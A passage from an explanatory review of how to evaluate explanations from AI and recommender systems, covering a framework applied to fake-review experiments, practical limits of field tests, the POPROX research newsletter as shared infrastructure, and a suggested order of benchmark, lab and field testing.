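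Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they could have improved a lot.

| Explanation of hotel reviews | Gain in accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
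| Random heat map | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Nearly all contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted this failure, though they already knew the results when they applied it.

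A heat map that highlights random words can't indicate whether a review is fake, yet people did 7 points better with one, perhaps because they read more closely. So researchers can reasonably drop a test if people have little room to improve, but not just because the explanation contains little information.

The estimates are also less certain for text and images. Every review is different, for example, so a reasoner could look perfect by memorising the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the result then depends on how the cases are grouped. The ceiling may also be too low if people know things the model doesn't, as a doctor does after examining a patient.

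### Practical limits

When the participants are professionals, their time is often the main constraint. The second fraud study covered 3,500 payments, which took the analysts about 45 hours, not counting the time penalties for referrals. With 2,700 payments in each of its seven conditions, the study would have taken nearly 240 hours. Researchers who can't get that much time should test fewer conditions.

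People may also read an explanation at first because it is new, then learn to ignore it, as the fraud analysts may have done. If an explanation takes practice to use, people may instead use it more over time. Comparing the first and last weeks of a test can reveal either pattern if the test is long enough. Two of the button tests ran for 16 weeks.

Consent is also difficult because people who use a commercial product rarely know which experiments they are in. Showing them an uninformative explanation, such as "selected for you", is easier to defend than showing them a false one. In a hospital or court, even an uninformative explanation may be unacceptable if it could distract someone from an important decision.

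A company might update its model or redesign a page during a test. The comparison stays fair if both groups get the change at the same time, but the result is an average over two versions of the product. Researchers should record which version each person used and, where possible, postpone updates.

Even a well-run test's results may not hold elsewhere. An explanation that helps with one model's mistakes may not help with another's, and new users may have different skills. The best check is to repeat the test in a second setting, as the button researchers did.

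### POPROX as shared infrastructure

Few academic researchers have a product with users for a live test, but they can share POPROX, the newsletter that Sun and colleagues used, which has been running since January 2025. As Higley, Burke and colleagues explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, subscribers have already agreed to take part in research, so researchers don't have to recruit participants for each new study. A daily email also gives a slow recommender time to run, which a website wouldn't.

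*POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* describes an arrangement in which researchers supply the recommender and computing power and get ethics approval from their own institution, while POPROX gives them anonymised reading records and survey answers. POPROX sends weekly questionnaires, which could help test whether readers understand why they received a story. For now, it supports fairly simple experiments and mainly serves researchers in the United States.

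The platform aims for about 10,000 subscribers. With a base rate of 30%, a test with two groups of 5,000 could detect a difference of about 2.6 percentage points, a relative lift of 9%. A test with four groups of 2,500 could detect a difference of 3.7 points. Either design could detect an explanation that makes a clear difference to readers, but not an effect as small as Netflix's.

Running such a service takes continual work, because subscribers leave if the newsletter is poor. Higley and colleagues started without any reading data, so they trained their recommender on a Microsoft dataset. The recommender could use only the headlines. The team still judges its selections partly by reading them. Subscribers also know they are research participants, which is why Holzleitner and colleagues describe POPROX experiments as part user study and part A/B test. People who volunteer for research may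 be more curious about explanations than ordinary readers.

Earlier projects often gave researchers only temporary access to users. NewsREEL let teams recommend stories on real news websites from 2014 to 2017. In a 2017 competition, 18 teams sent job recommendations to more than 900,000 users of XING, a professional network. Informfully offers free software for similar studies, but researchers normally have to find their own participants.

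### Which test should come first?

Since field tests are expensive, cheaper tests should narrow the choice of explanations first. A sensible order is:

1. **Benchmark.** Reject explanations that are false or offensive, and unfaithful ones if users need to know the model's real reasons. Because benchmark scores have been poor at predicting which explanations help most, they work better as a pass mark than as a ranking.
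2. **Laboratory study.** Have people make the real decision, not guess the AI's answer. Start with a pilot without explanations, then look for confusing text and large increases in over-reliance.
3. **Field test.** Try the one or two best candidates with the intended users, first in a realistic test if mistakes could do harm, then in the product.

Language models might help shorten the list of explanations before the laboratory study. Kenny and colleagues ran 14 models through adapted versions of five human experiments and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. On a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), the average agreement was 0.65. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.31.

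That is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Three of the five experiments ranked only three conditions, so a random order would be exactly right one time in six. On one of those three, two Claude models scored −0.5. Kenny and colleagues also left a text-classification task out of their main results because the models did so well without help that explanations could barely improve their scores. Their test of reliance compared explained advice with no AI and had no group that received advice alone. They recommend using models to choose candidates for human tests, not to replace those tests.

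Early tests can also reject good ideas. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a recommender for a Swiss news site that did much better with live readers than offline tests had predicted. A team can check for this by occasionally sending a low-scoring but harmless explanation on to the next stage. If it helps people as much as the high-scoring ones do, the earlier test is not a useful filter.
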